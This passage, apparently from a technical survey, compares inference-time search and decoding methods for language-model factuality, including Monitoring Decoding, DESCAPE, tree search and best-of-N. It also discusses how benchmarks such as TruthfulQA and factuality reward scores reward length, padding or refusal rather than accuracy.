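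| Base policy | Size of monitor | Greedy decoding | Universal self-consistency | Fine-grained self-consistency | Monitoring Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70 billion | 38.2 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70 billion | 43.6 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27 billion | 45.5 | 40.6 | 49.0 | 54.7 |

With Llama-2, Monitoring Decoding scores 4.7 points higher than selection among complete answers, a difference of about 19 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference could be partly due to chance. With Llama-3, it beats the fine-grained method by only two or three questions. Informativeness stayed above 95% for all three models, so the method didn't gain truthfulness by refusing to answer.

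More seriously, only Monitoring Decoding used the larger model, while the two self-consistency methods relied on the small base policy to choose or merge its own answers. As with WebGPT, which combined selection with web search, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from selection. The results on school mathematics suggest that the monitor's abilities matter a lot. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B rose from 60.9% to 79.9% with a monitor more than ten times its size, but reached only 49.6% with universal self-consistency.

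The main results don't include two tests that would have helped. The monitor could have scored complete answers from the base policy, using one pass over each answer. It could also have answered the questions alone, which would have shown whether the small model contributed anything besides speed.

Chang and colleagues also measured latency with Llama-2 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The self-consistency methods used eight sampled responses.

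| Method | Milliseconds per token | Compared with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 20 | 1 |
| Monitoring Decoding | 114 | 5.7 times |
| Universal self-consistency | 246 | 12.3 times |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | 317 | 15.9 times |

Monitoring Decoding took less than half as long as universal self-consistency, even with the larger model monitoring the output. But these timings are for a batch size of one. Selecting among complete answers would take much less time if the processor generated the eight responses in parallel. The reported throughput for Monitoring Decoding, 19 tokens per second, also doesn't match its latency, which implies about 9 tokens per second. The monitor also needs about 140 gigabytes of memory to store 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

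### A signal from inside the base policy

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, try to do without a second model. Their method, DESCAPE, aims to stop errors from snowballing by looking for signs of trouble before the model commits to a token. They first switched off the feed-forward parts of seven consecutive layers at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of correct answers to trivia questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 12 to 18 mattered most. For any candidate token $v$, the signal is the difference these layers make:

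$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{layers off}}(v)$$

The signal is near zero for words like "the" and higher for names and numbers. Ryu and colleagues also found that unusually high values were more common among hallucinated tokens than among others. Computing the signal exactly requires a second pass through the model, so they trained a small network, or probe, to predict it from one pass.

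DESCAPE is a beam search over tokens with five prefixes and 12 candidates for each. It adds the following to a prefix's score for each new token:

$$\log p(v) - 0.5\,\max(0,\ \delta(v) - 3) + 0.3\,\cdot\,\mathbf{1}[\,0.5 \le \delta(v) < 3\,]$$

One test question asks which country in Northern Europe has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. The reference answer is Estonia, but greedy decoding produces Finland. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Finland" has a probability of 0.5 and a signal of 5, while "Estonia" has a probability of 0.3 and a signal of 2. "Finland" then adds −1.69 to the score and "Estonia" adds −0.90, so the search ranks "Estonia" higher.

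| Base policy | Decoding | Truthful | Informative | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greedy | 62.9% | 69.9% | 47.1 |
| | Beam search by probability | 63.6% | 71.3% | 44.9 |
| | DESCAPE | 62.0% | 78.2% | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Greedy | 66.3% | 62.3% | 47.0 |
| | Beam search by probability | 66.9% | 63.2% | 48.2 |
| | DESCAPE | 67.6% | 65.3% | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Greedy | 65.0% | 60.9% | 40.7 |
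| | Beam search by probability | 65.5% | 62.7% | 41.4 |
| | DESCAPE | 66.4% | 62.8% | 40.8 |

The first two columns of results are for TruthfulQA. Truthfulness hardly changes for any of the models, and for Llama it falls slightly. Ryu and colleagues emphasise the product of truthfulness and informativeness, which rises from 44.4 to 48.5 for Llama, but that gain comes entirely from informativeness. The gain may be connected with the length of the answers. On another set of questions, DESCAPE's answers with Llama averaged 44 tokens, compared with 12 for greedy decoding.

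The FActScore results are harder to interpret. Llama's score for biographies rises by 20 points, while the scores of the other two models change by less than one point and remain below those of ordinary beam search. In a pilot with 100 prompts, adding the signal to the same beam search raised Llama's FActScore only from 57.8 to 61.6. The 20-point gain needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, because it appeared in only one of three models and was much smaller in that model's pilot. Tests this small are also noisy. In the pilot, two runs with identical settings gave products of 52.8 and 48.2 on TruthfulQA, a difference larger than Llama's gain in the main test.

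One result also casts doubt on the explanation. If the signal identified falsehoods, measuring it exactly should work at least as well as predicting it. But for Mistral, using the exact signal lowered truthfulness to 60.2%, well below greedy decoding, while using the probe's prediction raised it to 67.6%. The signal measures how much a token depends on certain layers, and both true and false names can depend on them heavily.

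DESCAPE's main advantage is speed. It took only 1.1 times as long per token as greedy decoding, and less time than ordinary beam search, partly because it has a rule for stopping early. Ryu and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, beam search and several other methods, but not with best-of-N. Ranking five complete responses by the same signal would show whether the search has to act token by token.

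### Longer answers to open questions

TruthfulQA and SimpleQA use questions with short answers. *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended instructions and treats each paragraph of a response as a segment. Its tree search serves mainly to produce training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first writes a batch of complete responses, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model scores them. Monte Carlo tree search then runs for up to 20 iterations to find a better response, stopping early if one scores 1.3 times as high as the best in the first batch.

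The same base model was trained on 78,000 responses chosen in three ways. GPT-4 then judged the trained models on two sets of instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

| Training responses | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 17.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
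| Best of the first batch | 20.5% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| Tree search | 25.0% | 23.1% | 25.9% |

On AlpacaEval 2, tree search leads best-of-N by 4.5 points, but correcting for length reduces the lead to 1.1 points, about as much as chance could produce. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from longer answers. The comparison also favors tree search because it started from the same first batch as best-of-N and then used more computation.

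Chan and colleagues also trained a process reward model on values from the search trees. It predicts both the average reward that follows from a paragraph and a share of the final reward, and a small network sets the weight of each. They used the model to choose among up to 16 complete responses and, separately, to guide a beam search over paragraphs. Results improved with more candidates in both cases. Beam search by probability did not improve with width, apparently because its candidates became too similar. A process reward model made for other kinds of reasoning did worse than theirs.

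Best-of-N and the beam search appear in separate charts, which both cover win rates of roughly 54 to 60%, so they can differ by only a few points. No experiment compares them at equal computation. The win rates measure which answer GPT-4 preferred, and an answer can win by being fuller or better organised without being more truthful.

### Why TruthfulQA is a weak test

Most of the evidence on truthfulness comes from TruthfulQA, where answers are usually short and leave little text to choose step by step. Ryu and colleagues told their models to answer in one sentence. Cheng and colleagues give an example that also appears in the TreeBoN study, which asks whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. Their tree search replies that unicorns were mythical creatures, that they were not real animals, and that they don't exist, although its first sentence already answers the question.

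If an answer has one sentence and each segment is a sentence, stepwise selection with 8 candidates is the same as best-of-8. With two sentences, the methods still differ little. In the earlier calculation, where each sentence was true with probability 0.7 and the scorer was perfect, stepwise selection beat best-of-8 by 23 percentage points for five sentences. For two sentences, the success rates are 99.99% and 99.5%, a lead of half a point. Monitoring Decoding and DESCAPE choose tokens, so they differ from best-of-N even within one sentence. But a one-sentence test measures only whether they can find the right word, not whether they can build a long answer without false statements, which is where choosing early should help most.

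Resampling also does not easily fix the errors on this test. In the HaluSearch experiment, a single sample from Llama was correct 24.5% of the time. If all questions were equally hard and the samples were independent, 20 samples would include a correct answer 99.6% of the time, but best-of-20 was correct only 43.5% of the time. Either the model hardly ever wrote a correct answer to many of the questions, or GPT-4 failed to recognise the correct answers it did write. A search over sentences faces both problems too, although a tree that generates far more text has more chances to find a rare correct answer.

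Results on TruthfulQA also depend heavily on how researchers grade the answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a baseline, as did two of the studies above. The results below don't involve selection.

| Study | What counts as a success | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Agrees with the reference answer | GPT-4 | 24.5% |
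| Amatya and colleagues | Agrees with the reference answer | GPT-4o | 41.6% |
| Ryu and colleagues | Truthful | GPT-4o-mini | 62.9% |

The definitions explain part of this spread, since a refusal is truthful but does not agree with a reference answer. The prompts and sampling also differed. The same model's result varies by 38 points, far more than tree search's lead over best-of-20 on this test, which was only 4 points with Llama and 8 with Qwen. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, but they also depend on the judge. When Amatya and colleagues had a second model regrade their TruthfulQA answers, up to a third of the labels changed.

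### What factuality scores reward

Long factual answers would be a better test, but they require a scorer that can measure factuality in long text. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tested how well such scores work as training targets by reproducing five methods that train models to be more factual and comparing them on four datasets with one base model. No method clearly improved on the base model. The only significant gains were a very small one on biographies and one that came from answers of a single sentence or less. The rewards had mostly encouraged longer answers, shorter answers or a certain format.

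Amatya and colleagues studied training, so applying their findings to search requires some inference. Selection cannot permanently worsen a model's behavior, but it favors high-scoring responses, so it can overoptimize for the same flaws.

One reward, from a method called FactGRPO, divides the number of supported claims $S$ by one more than the total number of claims $T$:

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

The formula gives longer answers higher scores at equal accuracy. If 80% of the claims are supported, a response with 5 claims scores 0.67 and one with 20 scores 0.76. The formula also does not measure relevance, so adding five true but irrelevant claims to the shorter response raises its score to 0.82. FactGRPO has a separate term for relevance, but it contributed little. About 36% of the biographies from the trained model contained supported claims that did not address the prompt.

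Stepwise selection could add such filler in every round. Suppose a prefix has five claims, three of them supported. One candidate sentence adds one true, relevant claim, and another adds two true claims about something else. The first brings the score to 4/6, or 0.67, and the second to 5/7, or 0.71, so the search keeps the irrelevant sentence. The model then continues from that sentence, which may take the answer further off topic. Best-of-N with the same score would also favor padded responses, but only if the model happened to pad a complete response.

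Scores can also favor answers with fewer claims. After a model was trained on short reference answers with a method called FAITH, the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. These biographies had the highest precision of all the methods, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but contained an average of 0.4 supported claims instead of 12. A search that scored prefixes by precision alone could similarly favor ending an answer after one safe claim.

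KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 point for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, attempting it earns $3p - 1$ on average, which is less than the reward for declining whenever $p$ is below two thirds. A value function trained on this reward would steer a search towards refusal on such questions. Users may want that, but the resulting rise in accuracy can be mistaken for better knowledge. The released KnowRL model raised its accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 2.0% to 5.7% by declining 93% of all questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

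FactGRPO's reward gives −1 to any response whose reasoning lacks the required layout. Fewer than 1% of the trained model's own answers on TruthfulQA had that layout, so a search using this reward would score nearly all such candidates −1 and have no basis for choosing among them.

Even a score without these biases contains a lot of random error. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore, which extracts claims from a response and checks each against web search results. When they ran it twice on the same responses, it extracted identical claims for fewer than half of them. A search that compares hundreds of prefixes will often keep one because its score was too high by chance.

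VeriScore's errors are also mainly wrong rejections. Two people checked 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search engine finds no support for it, so a tree search using VeriScore would tend to drop accurate but obscure details early and continue with facts that are easy to find. Filtering out irrelevant claims would reduce padding, but the study's automatic filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept and only 55% of those it removed, so a search that used it would also lose many relevant claims.
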